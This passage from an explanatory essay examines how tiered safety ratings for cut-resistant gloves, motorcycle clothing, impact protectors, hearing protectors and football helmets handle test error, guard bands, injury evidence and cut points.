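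score = (C + T) / C

The technician repeats the sequence five times and averages the scores.

The method works for fabrics that the blade cuts through before it dulls. Glass and steel fibres, however, dull the blade during the test, so it needs more cycles to cut through, and the technician counts those extra cycles as cut resistance. Deffrenne, who managed the laboratory of the glove maker MAPA, wrote in *How to evaluate glove cut ratings* (2010) that the test therefore overestimates the cut resistance of highly resistant materials.

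The cotton corrects only part of this error. In an invented case, a blade that stayed sharp would cut the cotton in 1 cycle and the glove in 9, for a score of 10 and a level of 4. If the blade dulls instead, the glove takes 48 cycles and the second piece of cotton takes 3. The cotton average is then 2, and the score is 50/2, or 25, well into level 5. The score is too high because the cotton average understates how dull the blade was during most of the 48 cycles.

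Deffrenne also considered the force of five newtons too low for industrial hazards. It is only the minimum for level B in the straight-blade test, and a test at that force gives little direct information about a glove for heavy sheet metal.

The 2016 edition of EN 388 limited the rotating-blade test to 60 cycles, after which the laboratory must check whether the blade has gone dull. If it has, the maker must use the straight-blade test. According to *Cut protection for hands*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, committees disagreed about what the maker should then print. The British committee wanted an X in place of the rotating-blade score. The European committee would let the maker print that score beside the letter from the straight-blade test and tell users in the instructions to rely on the letter. BSI pointed out that, under the European approach, a glove that had dulled the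 blade could carry the same code as one that hadn't.

Buyers wanted to know which letter corresponded to their old level 5. BSI answered that the two scores are unrelated. One glove may reach level 5 because its fibres resist the blade and another because its glass dulls the blade. Drawing a fresh blade across each glove once will give different results, so no conversion table could give both the right letter. A committee could have added a level 6 at a score of 40 and a level 7 at 80, but these levels would have sorted strong gloves partly by how quickly they dull blades.

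A glove once rated 5 might now be rated C, even though its fabric hasn't changed. BSI advised buyers that such a glove was still suitable if they had few cut injuries. This sensible advice relies on the employer's own injury record rather than on either score.

### Abrasion times and crash injuries

Researchers have compared laboratory results with injuries more directly for motorcycle clothing. Riders who fall often slide along the road, which can wear through a jacket or trousers and then skin. The 2002 European standard EN 13595 used a measure called abrasion time, which comes from the Cambridge test. A machine drops a piece of fabric onto a moving abrasive belt and records the seconds until a hole opens.

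Courtney's *Impact abrasion resistance of leather in motorcyclists' PPE* describes how the machine drops the fabric 50 mm onto a coarse 60-grit belt moving at 8 metres per second and presses it down with a force of 49 newtons. A thin copper wire behind the fabric breaks when the belt wears through the fabric. The laboratory uses a standard denim to correct for belt wear, as with the cotton in the glove test.

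Each of the standard's two levels has several cut points, because some parts of the body hit the road harder and more often than others. The times below come from *Stars or Standards?* (de Rome, 2018), a review of motorcycle clothing for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity.

| Zone of the garment | Level 1 minimum | Level 2 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1: high risk, such as elbows and knees (also needs impact protectors) | 4.0 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
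| 2: high abrasion risk | 4.0 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| 3: moderate risk | 1.8 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 4: relatively low risk | 1.0 second | 1.5 seconds |

The zones are based on work by R. I. Woods at Cambridge University, who mapped the damage on 100 suits that riders had crashed in. All but one of the suits were leather, so his results did not necessarily hold for modern textiles. Ivers, de Rome and colleagues later checked the map against the injuries of 117 riders who had crashed. Zone 1 had 43.9 per cent of all injuries, and Zones 2 to 4 had 18.0, 16.7 and 11.5 per cent. This supports the order of the zones but doesn't show whether 4 seconds is the right minimum for an elbow.

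For *Abrasion resistance of motorcycle protective clothing worn by Australian motorcyclists* (2015), Meredith, Clarke and colleagues recruited riders from four Australian hospitals after crashes, recorded their injuries, and collected their clothing or bought identical items. They cut samples from undamaged parts of each garment and tested them on a Cambridge machine. They fitted a curve relating abrasion time to soft-tissue injuries such as cuts and grazes, leaving out bruises and any material that had not been hit.

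Each extra second of abrasion time multiplied a rider's odds of escaping injury (the chance of escaping it divided by the chance of being injured) by 1.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.035 to 1.595. Three extra seconds would multiply the odds by about 2.1. If 53 per cent of riders are injured in clothing that lasts 1 second, this implies that 35 per cent would be injured in clothing that lasts 4 seconds. The lower end of the interval would imply 50 per cent, which is hardly any benefit, and the upper end would imply 22 per cent.

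Meredith and colleagues called these results preliminary. Their machine wore fabric away more slowly than certification laboratories' machines, so they multiplied each measured time by an unvalidated scaling factor. A wrong factor would leave the ranking of garments unchanged but would move some of them across the cut points. If the true times were 20 per cent shorter, a fabric recorded at 4.5 seconds would last only 3.6 seconds and fail Level 1 at the elbow. The reported regression also included only abrasion time, so it did not adjust for each rider's speed.

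They arranged for Deakin University to retest the materials, and the link between abrasion time and injury looked weaker in the later paper. *Validation of the abrasion resistance test protocols and performance criteria of EN13595* (Meredith, Hurren and colleagues, 2017) reported a "marginal association", which usually means that the evidence is close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and described its findings as qualified support for the standard.

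The injury probabilities from the 2017 study by Meredith and colleagues look inconsistent at first. The abstract gives a 40 to 60 per cent chance of injury for Level 1 garments, while the highlights give 40 to 53 per cent for the Level 1 criteria and 19 per cent for Level 2. De Rome, a co-author, cites the study for a 37 per cent chance at 4 seconds and 53 per cent at 1 second.

Most of the difference disappears when Level 1 is treated as several cut points. De Rome's figures are for the longest and shortest times that Level 1 requires, 4 seconds in Zones 1 and 2 and 1 second in Zone 4. If each second changes the odds by the same factor, her figures imply a factor of 1.24, close to the preliminary 1.285, and the 1.8 seconds for Zone 3 corresponds to 49 per cent. The percentages at the Level 1 minimums therefore range from about 37 to 53, which nearly matches the highlights. The 60 per cent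 in the abstract is probably a looser rounding, since even a fabric that failed instantly would give 58 per cent on this curve. The 19 per cent for Level 2 presumably refers to the 7-second minimum, where the same curve gives 23 per cent.

This curve has no natural place for a cut point. The chance of injury falls by only about one percentage point between 3.9 and 4.1 seconds, although a fabric at 3.9 fails Level 1 at the elbow and one at 4.1 passes. A curve of this type is always smooth, so it wouldn't show a sudden step in the risk even if there were one. A committee would set its minimum near 6.6 seconds if it accepted a 25 per cent chance of injury, and at 4 seconds if it accepted 37 per cent.

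The upper part of the curve is also based on few garments. In the 2015 analysis, only 10 of 102 garments met the Level 1 times, including 9 of the 41 designed for motorcycling. The average abrasion time was 1.25 seconds for jackets and other upper garments and 0.98 seconds for lower ones. Because most of the evidence comes from clothing well below the 4-second and 7-second cut points, the study supports the view that longer abrasion times are better, but is much weaker evidence for where to set a cut point between 3 and 7 seconds.

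### Impact protectors and four injuries

Riders also wear foam or plastic pads over the shoulders, elbows, hips and knees to soften blows, and a separate standard, EN 1621-1, covers these. A laboratory drops a 5 kg weight from 1 metre onto three places on each pad and measures how much force passes through, in kilonewtons (kN), so lower results are better. Level 1 allows an average of up to 35 kN, with no single result above 50 kN. For Level 2, those limits are 20 kN and 30 kN.

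Assigning a level discards information in two steps, first by reducing the three forces to an average and a maximum, then by reducing these to a pass or a fail. For example, a protector that transmits 20, 20 and 50 kN and one that transmits 34 kN each time both meet Level 1. The first has a lower average, 30 kN against 34, but it has a weak spot that lets through much more force than any part of the second.

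In *Energy attenuation performance of impact protection worn by motorcyclists in real-world crashes*, Albanese, Gibson and colleagues (2017) examined which of these figures was related to injury. Of 90 riders admitted to Australian hospitals after crashes, they could inspect the clothing of 62. Nineteen of those 62 wore impact protectors, 76 in total, but only 26 of the protectors were in places that were hit during the crash. Riders had four injuries beneath those 26 protectors, all fractures of the collarbone, shoulder blade or elbow.

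| Measure of the protector | Result for the 26 struck protectors |
|---|---|
| Met Level 1 | 3 injuries behind 22 that passed (14%), 1 behind 4 that failed (25%); p = 0.5 |
| Average force | No association (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.91–1.24 per kN) |
| Maximum force | Odds of injury rose by a factor of 1.1 per kN (95% confidence interval 1.01–1.2) |

The numbers are too small to conclude that the maximum force predicts injury but the pass mark derived from it doesn't. If four injuries fell at random among the 26 protectors, at least one would land behind the four failures about half the time, hence the p-value of 0.5. At least two would land there about one time in ten, so meeting the usual 5 per cent standard would have required three of the four injuries to occur behind the failures. The pass/fail comparison could have detected only a very large difference, so not finding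 one is weak evidence that the pass mark doesn't predict injury.

The positive result for maximum force is also weak. Albanese and colleagues tested hardness and the two forces, and three independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Their regression also adjusted for the rider's age and weight and the speed of the crash. Four injuries are very few for that many variables; a common rule of thumb is about ten per variable. Compounded over a 10 kN increase in maximum force, the confidence interval runs from a 10 per cent increase in the odds of injury to a sixfold increase.

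The conference abstract *Protective Clothing and Impact Protection for Motorcyclists* (2016) is an earlier account of what appears to be the same sample, with four injuries and 83 per cent of protectors meeting the standard. It reports no association between injury and a protector's energy attenuation (how much of the blow it absorbs), and suggests that other characteristics may matter more. One analysis of four injuries found a relationship and another did not, so a larger sample is needed before anyone uses the relationship to set a limit.

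Albanese and colleagues nevertheless argued that the committee could lower the limit without requiring anything makers weren't already producing. Their curve put the chance of injury below 20 per cent at a maximum force of 35 kN and much higher at the permitted 50 kN, and 77 per cent of the 76 protectors already stayed below 35 kN. The evidence that makers can meet a lower limit is much stronger than the evidence behind the risk curve. A limit based on the same four injuries would also be biased, because the cut point would be picked from the data.

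### From seconds to classes

EN 13595 had crash evidence behind it, but few makers used it. Its title limited it to professional riders, and many companies thought it too strict for everyone else. They could avoid testing by not describing their clothing as protective. De Rome reports a test of popular brands in which only two of ten jackets and four of eleven pairs of trousers lasted 4 seconds. The trousers in her chart lasted either 0.6 seconds or less or at least 6.8 seconds, so any cut point between those times would have passed the same pairs.

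France then issued a protocol with lower requirements, and the European committee began work on a less demanding standard for ordinary riders. Meanwhile, European legislation from 2016 made compliance compulsory from April 2018, according to *Have we taken a step back in rider safety?* (2022), an article from the British motorcycling site Bennetts BikeSocial. The committee based its new requirements on the performance of materials in use in 2016, so that makers could meet their legal duty. The resulting standard, EN 17092, appeared in March 2020.

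The new standard has three main classes, A, AA and AAA, with AAA the highest. Classes B and C are separate categories rather than lower grades. B is for garments without impact protectors, and C is for garments that riders wear over or under others.

EN 17092 also replaced the abrasion test with the Darmstadt method, in which a machine spins fabric samples on three arms above a concrete surface and then lets them drop and slide to a stop. Laboratories use four set speeds, the fastest equivalent to about 120 km/h. A fabric passes at a given speed if none of nine samples has a hole of 5 mm or more in the layer nearest the body.

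Glove laboratories measure a load and then report a tier, but laboratories running the Darmstadt test never measure a time to failure. A fabric that barely survives the slide gets the same pass as one that could have gone twice as far. Courtney, writing for SATRA, explains that makers have to predict the class and zone before the test, and that a pass doesn't show how close the fabric is to the next class. The Cambridge test gives a time to failure in seconds, so makers can compare two fabrics and see which one is worth improving. Some makers use it during development even when they intend to certify to EN 17092.

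The change of test makes it hard to tell how far the requirements fell. Courtney says results from the two tests can't be compared because they are in different forms. Bennetts BikeSocial reports that unnamed experts took fabrics that had passed on the Darmstadt machine and tested them on the Cambridge one. This gives a rough match between the results for those fabrics, but not a general conversion.

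| Requirement | Zone 1 (seconds on the Cambridge machine) | Zone 2 (seconds on the Cambridge machine) |
|---|---|---|
| EN 13595 Level 2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| EN 13595 Level 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| EN 17092 class AAA (estimated equivalent) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| EN 17092 class AA (estimated equivalent) | 0.75 | 0.4 |

Bennetts BikeSocial summarised this as a fall in protection of up to 90 per cent, but that figure measures time on a test machine, which drops from 4.0 seconds to 0.4. On the curve through de Rome's two figures, the chance of a soft-tissue injury would rise from 37 per cent at 4.0 seconds to about 56 per cent at 0.4. For Zone 1, moving from the Level 1 minimum to the AAA minimum would raise it from 37 to about 51 per cent. These rough estimates, which come from a marginal association, suggest a real loss much smaller than 90 per cent. They apply only to garments that just meet the minimum, and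 some makers exceed it comfortably.

Chris Hurren, a materials scientist at Deakin University and a co-author of the 2017 study, gave an example in webBikeWorld's *New motorcycle clothing standard (Pt 3)*. His group sent ordinary denim, similar to that in Levi's 501 jeans, to two European laboratories with Darmstadt machines, and it passed at 75 km/h on both. On the Cambridge machine it lasted 0.6 seconds, or about 5 metres of sliding. He wrote that such jeans could qualify for class AA with adequate seams and some padding.

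Part of the disagreement is about which road surface a test should imitate. Hurren reported in his talk slides, *MotoCAP and the Science of a Motorcycle Crash*, that the Cambridge belt wears fabric about as fast as chip seal, a rough surface of stones pressed into tar that is common on rural roads in Australia and New Zealand. Chip seal was 4.5 times as abrasive as asphalt, which the concrete in the Darmstadt test imitates. Denim that lasts 0.6 seconds on chip seal might therefore last about 2.7 seconds on an asphalt city street. A standard based on asphalt could be reasonable for urban riders but poor for rural ones, and Hurren advises New Zealanders not to rely on EN 17092. He has an interest in the matter because he helped design the tests for MotoCAP, an Australian and New Zealand scheme that gives motorcycle clothing star ratings.

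Hurren also asked whether the concrete would clog or become polished with use. Spädt, Moulefera and colleagues (2021), in *Low-cost test setup for motorcycle protective clothing abrasion examination*, warned that a film of worn material on the surface can distort the result. The British edition of the published standard, BSI's *Protective garments for motorcycle riders* (2020), includes a reference fabric and steps for cleaning and calibrating the concrete before a test. These should reduce the problem, and they make results more consistent between laboratories, but they don't establish whether a pass predicts fewer injuries.

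The lack of injury evidence is the more serious objection. In 2018, while EN 17092 was still a draft, de Rome wrote that no scientific basis for its requirements was publicly available. She expected it to run alongside EN 13595 until at least 2023 and urged researchers to use that time to check the new requirements against real crashes. But EN 17092 replaced EN 13595 as soon as it was published, and national bodies had until March 2023 to withdraw any conflicting standards. The British committee recorded reservations, but these were about extra checks by certification bodies that the text left out and a footwear standard that still cited the withdrawn abrasion test.

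No published study since 2020 appears to have compared the injuries of riders in class A, AA and AAA clothing. Spädt and colleagues doubted that the standard matched real accidents, but they built a cheaper abrasion machine from a workshop grinder and collected no crash data. Some specialists have kept the old measure. In January 2022, Bennetts BikeSocial reported plans for a voluntary British standard, BS 13595, for high-performance clothing, which police forces wanted for their own riders. *Aspects of Design Thinking, Material and Usability Engineering*, a 2025 study of a new suit for motorcycle police, still used the EN 13595 method to measure abrasion.

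## Products whose results fall near a boundary

Repeated tests of the same product can give results on either side of a cut point. If a laboratory tests a glove twice, it may get 1,520 grams the first time and 1,480 the second, so the glove is an A4 on one result and an A3 on the other. One of those labels is a misclassification, meaning it puts the glove in a tier where its true value doesn't belong. ASTM makes no statement about whether the cut test reads too high or too low overall, because no reference material has an accepted cutting load. A glove's true value here therefore means the average result that many laboratories would get.

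### Error within and between laboratories

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one operator tests the same material on the same machine within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when operators, machines and laboratories differ. ASTM measured both for the straight-blade test in 2022. Eight laboratories volunteered, and the published figures come from seven of them, each of which tested seven materials three times.

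The last column of the table, calculated from ASTM's figures, gives the chance that a randomly chosen laboratory would assign a different level from the one for the average load, if errors follow a normal distribution.

| Material | Average load (grams) | Level | Standard deviation within a laboratory | Standard deviation between laboratories | Chance of a different level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
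| Polyester and nylon, polyurethane palm | 216 | A1 | 11 | 86 | 43% |
| Polyethylene knit | 370 | A1 | 31 | 64 | 3% |
| Neoprene | 497 | A1 | 18 | 34 | 46% |
| Aramid knit | 1,349 | A3 | 61 | 129 | 12% |
| Glass, polyethylene and polyester | 1,677 | A4 | 58 | 368 | 39% |
| Steel blend, lighter | 3,123 | A6 | 119 | 600 | 49% |
| Steel blend, heavier | 9,384 | A9 | 362 | 1,468 | 1% |

A precise test doesn't guarantee a consistent rating when a product's average is close to a cut point. The laboratories agreed closely on neoprene, but its average is 3 grams below the cut point for A2, so it is almost equally likely to be rated A1 or A2. The heavier steel blend had the largest error of all, but it is nearly certain to be rated A9 because its average is far above the last cut point.

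For the glass blend, the error between laboratories is six times the error within one. A maker whose laboratory measures about 1,677 grams could repeat the test there and get an A4 nearly every time, although about two in five other laboratories would give the product a different level. Averaging more tests from the same laboratory barely helps, because it can remove only the error within that laboratory, which is 58 grams, and not the error between laboratories, which is about 363 grams. ASTM also gives a reproducibility limit, the difference that two laboratories' results should exceed only one time in 20. For this blend the limit is 1,030 grams, which is wider than the A4 range.

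Seven laboratories are too few to estimate these figures precisely. The true value behind the 368-gram estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 810 grams, and a single unusual laboratory may account for much of the estimate.

Laboratories seem to agree better on the order of materials than on their loads. *Cut Protection Performance Test for Measuring Cut Resistance of Materials* (Tejani, Blocker and colleagues, 1997) reported a trial of an earlier version of the test, in which seven laboratories ranked ten materials consistently even though their values varied. This could happen if some laboratories read high on everything and others read low, which would preserve the ranking but move materials across fixed tier boundaries. The materials were also fairly easy to rank, since they ranged from thin latex to reinforced composites. The committee later worked to reduce the variability,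 and *Improvements in the Measurement of Cut Protection Performance* (Yarborough and Schiffelbein, 2005) describes extensive trials of the machines and calibration materials, but the 2022 figures suggest that plenty of variability remains. A buyer choosing between two gloves will usually learn more from one laboratory's results for both than from labels based on results from two different laboratories.

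### The price of a guard band

Suppose the test error has a standard deviation of 100 grams, which is larger than ASTM's figure within a laboratory for this kind of glove and smaller than its figure between laboratories. The chance that a glove tests below a cut point is

Φ((cut point − true value) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations from its mean. For a glove with a true value of 1,550 grams and a cut point of 1,500, this is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent. Nearly a third of such gloves would miss the A4 they deserve. By the same arithmetic, 31 per cent of gloves with a true value of 1,450 grams would get an A4 they don't deserve.

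A laboratory can reduce the second kind of mistake with a guard band, a margin added to the cut point to allow for test error. In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of values are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If the laboratory adds that margin, 164.5 grams, to the 1,500-gram cut point and awards an A4 only above about 1,665 grams, a glove whose true value is 1,500 grams will be rated A4 5 per cent of the time.

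| True cutting load (grams) | Passes with a pass mark of 1,500 | Passes with a pass mark of 1,665 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 1,450 | 31% | 2% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,550 | 69% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 84% | 26% |
| 1,700 | 98% | 64% |
| 1,800 | 99.9% | 91% |

The guard band protects buyers but disadvantages makers whose gloves are good enough. The 1,550-gram glove now passes only 13 per cent of the time. A glove needs a true value of about 1,830 grams to have a 95 per cent chance of passing, because it has to clear the cut point by two margins, one to protect the buyer and one to protect the maker.

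ASTM found a standard deviation of 368 grams between laboratories for the glass blend. At that figure, the same 5 per cent rule would put the pass mark at 2,105 grams, almost at the start of A5, and make A4 nearly useless. A more precise test would fail fewer gloves that belong in A4. If the standard deviation fell from 100 grams to 50, the pass mark would drop to 1,582 grams and the 1,550-gram glove would pass 26 per cent of the time.

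### Rules for accepting and rejecting

The standard guidance on these decisions is *Evaluation of measurement data*, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) in 2012 and usually called JCGM 106 after the joint committee of measurement organisations that wrote it. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which a product's true value must meet for the product to count as good, from the acceptance limit, which its measured value must meet for it to pass. The interval between the two limits is called the guard band.

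Under simple acceptance, the two limits are the same. Both glove scales work this way. The guide also calls this rule shared risk, because the maker and the buyer each bear the consequences of some mistakes. A product measured exactly at the limit has a 50 per cent chance of being on the wrong side of it, so the parties usually agree first on how large the measurement uncertainty may be. In one example, for checking measuring instruments, the expanded uncertainty (two standard deviations) may be at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument. Some electrical laboratories instead tightly control their equipment, room conditions and staff training, then treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible.

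Guarded acceptance sets the acceptance limit stricter than the tier boundary, as in the 1,665-gram example. The gap between the two, called the guard band, is often two standard deviations, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad product to 2.3 per cent at most. For the A4 glove, the pass mark would then be 1,700 grams. EN 388's abrasion test has a cruder margin built in because it uses the worst result from four specimens, which is on average about one standard deviation below their mean.

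Guarded rejection moves the acceptance limit the other way, so that a failure is strong evidence of a bad product. OIML's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only for a reading of about 107 km/h or more. An authority that wanted 95 per cent confidence before withdrawing an A4 glove would similarly act only on results below about 1,335 grams. Between 1,335 and 1,665 grams, neither the maker nor the authority could prove its case, so the outcome depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

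The guide leaves the choice of limits to business and policy, but the critical probability from the glove-buying example, K/(K + L), shows what each rule implies. Here K is the cost of rejecting a good glove and L the cost of accepting a bad one. A 5 per cent limit suits a buyer for whom a wrong acceptance costs 19 times as much as a wrong rejection, and simple acceptance suits one for whom they cost the same. The radar rule treats an undeserved ticket as 999 times worse than a missed one. (Some AI developers take a similarly cautious view when they treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold because their tests can't rule it out.)

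For gloves, a ratio of 19 is hard to justify by injuries alone, because if risk falls smoothly with cutting load, a 1,480-gram glove protects almost as well as a 1,520-gram one. The better argument for a guard band is that a buyer who pays for an A4 glove should get one.

The probability that a particular glove is bad also depends on what the laboratory knew beforehand. With an error of 100 grams and no other information, a result of 1,520 means there is a 42 per cent chance that the true value is below 1,500. If the maker's earlier batches averaged 1,800 grams with a standard deviation of 100, the result is more likely to be an unusually low reading, and the chance falls to about 1 per cent. This assumes that the new batch came from the same process, since a change of yarn, for example, would make the earlier results a poor guide.

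OIML gives the example of a factory where 90 of every 100 resistors meet the specification. With guard bands of half a standard deviation, inspectors accept 83 of the 90 good resistors and 1 of the 10 bad ones. The share of bad resistors among those shipped falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but 7 of the 16 rejected resistors are good. Inspectors would wrongly accept and wrongly reject fewer resistors if the factory rarely made any near the limits.

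### What narrower tiers cost

An error of 100 grams upwards moves a glove into the next tier if the glove was within 100 grams of the upper cut point. If gloves are spread evenly over a tier of width w, that is 100/w of them. An error downwards does the same at the lower cut point. The misclassified share is therefore the average size of the error divided by w. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the average size is √(2/π) × σ, so

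misclassified share ≈ 0.8σ/w

With an error of 100 grams, the share of wrong labels rises from 4 per cent in a tier 2,000 grams wide, like the old American level 4, to 11 per cent in one 700 grams wide, like A4.

Each wrong label is less misleading, though. A glove in the wrong 2,000-gram tier has a midpoint 2,000 grams away from the right one, while a glove in the wrong 700-gram tier is off by 700. Multiplying the share by the distance gives about 80 grams per glove in both cases. The total error also has to include the spread within the tier. For evenly spread gloves, the mean squared error of a midpoint guess is the sum of the two sources, w²/12 + σ². The table gives results for an error of 100 grams and for the 368 grams between laboratories. (The formula for the misclassified share overcounts when errors are often larger than the tier, and the table corrects for this.)

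| Tier width (grams) | Wrong tier, error of 100 g | Typical error of a midpoint guess | Wrong tier, error of 368 g | Typical error of a midpoint guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 586 g | 15% | 685 g |
| 700 | 11% | 225 g | 41% | 420 g |
| 300 | 27% | 132 g | 69% | 378 g |

Narrower tiers always give a buyer a better estimate of the cutting load, but they also make a wrong label more likely. A safety manager estimating loads should prefer the narrow tiers, while wrong labels matter more to a company that writes "A4 or higher" into a contract and may end up in a dispute about it. A tier would need to be about 2,900 grams wide to keep misclassification between laboratories to 10 per cent at an error of 368 grams. The 2016 revision therefore gave buyers more detail than different laboratories can reliably agree on, at least for materials like the glass blend.

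Narrowing the tiers also helps less as they get narrower. With an error of 368 grams, narrowing the tiers from 700 grams to 300 reduces the typical error of a guess by only 42 grams. When a tier is as narrow as one standard deviation of the test, printing the exact result instead would reduce the typical error by only 4 per cent.

### Retests of gloves on sale

The glove maker ATG found this kind of disagreement when it retested ten gloves from eight unnamed competitors. Each glove carried a letter for the straight-blade test and an X in place of a rotating-blade score. Six of the letters matched ATG's results and four didn't. One glove marked F tested as E, another marked F tested as D, one marked E tested as D, and another marked E tested as F.

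ATG sells cut-resistant gloves and tested its competitors' products in its own laboratory, though the laboratory is accredited. It published the levels but not the forces, the number of specimens or the uncertainty, and didn't explain how it chose the gloves. ATG mainly wanted to show that a high letter doesn't guarantee a high level on the rotating-blade test, where the ten gloves scored between 1 and 4.

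Test error could roughly account for the mismatches. They occurred in four of the six gloves marked E or F and in none of the four marked C or D, which fits ASTM's finding that laboratories disagree by more grams at higher loads. The largest mismatch, from F to D, means a drop of at least 8 newtons, or about 816 grams. That minimum is within the 1,030 grams by which ASTM would expect two laboratories to differ on the glass blend, but the actual drop may have been larger.

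Ten gloves are too few to tell whether makers exaggerate or the mismatches arose by chance. Three of the four gloves that didn't match their labels tested lower, but if each mismatch were equally likely to go either way, at least three of four would be lower 31 per cent of the time. Two of those three were also marked F, the highest letter, so they couldn't have tested higher than their labels.

Independent retests of cut levels are hard to find. The European Commission's *Personal protective equipment*, a factsheet on joint checks by national authorities, reports that one laboratory tested 131 products in four categories, including cycling helmets, and 31 per cent did not meet the requirements. In Britain, BSIF's *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of products failed performance tests, whereas 96 per cent of those from its registered suppliers met every requirement.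 BSIF, a trade federation, encourages buyers to use those suppliers. Neither set of figures is specific to gloves, and both count products that failed outright, which is a different problem from being rated a level too high.

### Hearing protectors and the people who wear them

In Australia and New Zealand, earmuffs and earplugs carry a class from 1 to 5 under the joint standard AS/NZS 1270. The class depends on the SLC80, an estimate of the noise reduction in decibels (dB) that about 80 per cent of wearers should get. WorkSafe Victoria's *Hearing protection* lists the classes as 10 to 13 dB, 14 to 17, 18 to 21, 22 to 25, and 26 or more. Each class matches a band of noise exposure, so a worker who averages 97 dB over eight hours needs class 3. According to WorkSafe Victoria, matching class to exposure is the simplest and most widely used way to choose a protector.

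People get very different protection from the same device, so a 4 dB class is less coarse than it seems, even though a laboratory can rate the device to the nearest decibel. In one maker's figures, reproduced in *Pure tone audiometry with and without specific ear protectors*, the standard deviation between wearers was 5 to 7 dB, depending on the pitch of the sound. Suppose it is 6 dB and two earplugs differ by 2 dB on average. A random wearer of the better earplug would then have a 59 per cent chance of getting more protection than a random wearer of the other, compared with 50 per cent if the earplugs were identical. Even with a difference of 4 dB, a full class, the chance would be only 68 per cent.

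Earplugs often block much less noise at work than their labels state. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Earplugs in Preventing Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* measured how much noise one model of earplug, rated at 25 dB, blocked for workers at a Chinese car-parts factory. The results ranged from 0 to 26 dB with a median of 5, and 37 per cent of the workers got no measurable protection. The same model performed like a class 5 device for some workers and fell short of class 1 for most.

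The Australian and New Zealand standard is meant to allow for this. OSH, then New Zealand's workplace safety service, explains in *Occupational Noise Exposure* (2003) that laboratories test protectors on inexperienced people, who fit their own. At each pitch, the laboratory subtracts one standard deviation from the average to get a figure that about 84 per cent of users should reach. Even so, OSH warns that a badly fitted earplug can lose more than one class. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, tells employers in *Accounting for 'real world' factors* to assume 4 dB less protection than standard tests predict, which is also the width of a class.

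Taking a protector off for a few minutes can affect protection more than any of these differences. WorkSafe Victoria calculates that a 30 dB protector gives only 18 dB overall if it is worn for 98.6 per cent of the exposure, which means going without it for just under seven minutes in an eight-hour shift. By the same calculation, a 26 dB protector gives 17.8 dB and the 30 dB one gives 18.2 dB before rounding, so the 4 dB advantage shrinks to 0.4 dB. Decimal places on a label would encourage buyers to pay for differences that wearers would rarely notice, when comfort and fit would help them more.

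The average is still useful even though results vary between wearers. An employer with 500 workers who all wear their earplugs properly would benefit from a model that blocks 2 dB more noise on average, even though no individual worker could be sure of benefiting. OSH says that devices within a class "can vary substantially" and recommends using the detailed test data to choose among them. A broad class is a fair summary for one worker choosing one pair, but the full data are more useful for a large purchase.

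### Helmets that test about the same

The National Football League (NFL) and its players' association instead use test results to determine where the tier ends. Every year, they test how well helmets reduce the force of a blow to the head. On the NFL's poster for players, *2026 Helmet Laboratory Testing Performance Results* (2026), the green group contains the helmets that a statistical analysis found to perform similarly to the top-ranked ones. Players may still wear yellow helmets, which are "Not Recommended", but not red ones. As of the 2026 season, every helmet outside the green group is marked as not recommended, according to the NFL's *Helmet Laboratory Testing Performance Results* (2026).

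Grouping by statistical difference avoids telling players that one helmet is better than another when the tests can't distinguish them. Bicycle helmets give a rough guide to how much repeated tests vary. *How Well Do Popular Bicycle Helmets Protect* found that the standard deviation of repeated tests was below 10 per cent of the average in 87 per cent of cases. At 10 per cent, with three impacts per helmet, the difference between two helmets' averages would have a standard error of about 8 per cent, so a 5 per cent lead could easily be due to chance.

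The poster nevertheless lists the green helmets in order, with a bar for each. That order depends partly on the type of impact. Riddell's Axiom is fifth on the main list, first in the test for quarterbacks, and ninth of 13 in the test for offensive linemen, which includes some models designed for that position. The helmet may really handle some kinds of blow better than others, but players have reason not to read much into a difference of a few places on the main list.

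Statistical groups still need a boundary, which can separate products whose scores aren't clearly different. Suppose that lower scores are better, that only differences above 2 points are statistically clear, and that three helmets score 10.0, 11.5 and 13.0. If the rule compares every helmet with the leader, the second joins the top group and the third doesn't, even though the difference between those two isn't statistically clear. If more testing reduced the detectable difference to 1 point, the second helmet would also drop out of the group, even though the helmet itself hadn't changed. A statistically clear difference may also be too small to affect injuries, and the rankings leave out fit and long-term durability.

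Helmets also change groups as newer models improve. The NFL (2021) reported that all the helmets then in the yellow group had been top performers when they were introduced. A year later, the NFL (2022) ranked 47 models and moved six from top-performing to not recommended. A player whose helmet moves from green to yellow therefore can't tell from the colour whether it protects him less than it did last season.

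## How makers and buyers respond to tiers

Makers know where most cut points are and can design products to reach them. A glove maker, for example, knows that cut-resistance level A5 starts at 2,200 grams and can choose the yarn accordingly. Football helmets are an exception. A helmet's colour depends partly on how rival helmets perform, so its maker can't be sure where the green group will end.

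### Why improvement stops at a cut point

Suppose each extra 100 grams of cutting load that a glove can withstand costs the maker 5 cents a pair, and buyers see only the level on the label. Improving a glove from 1,500 grams to 2,100 costs 30 cents, but the maker can't charge more for it because it is still an A4. Another 100 grams costs 5 cents more and lets the maker charge the A5 price.

If buyers pay 40 cents more for an A5, the maker earns the most profit at exactly 2,200 grams. If they pay only 30 cents more, the maker earns the most at 1,500, and a maker whose glove reaches 1,900 grams can save 20 cents by using less of the expensive fibre. Either way, a glove in the middle of the tier is less profitable. Because makers have different costs and customers, some will settle at 1,500 grams and others at 2,200. Economists call this bunching, an excess of products just on the favourable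 side of a cut point. If the label gave the load and buyers paid 6 cents for each extra 100 grams, small improvements would also be profitable.

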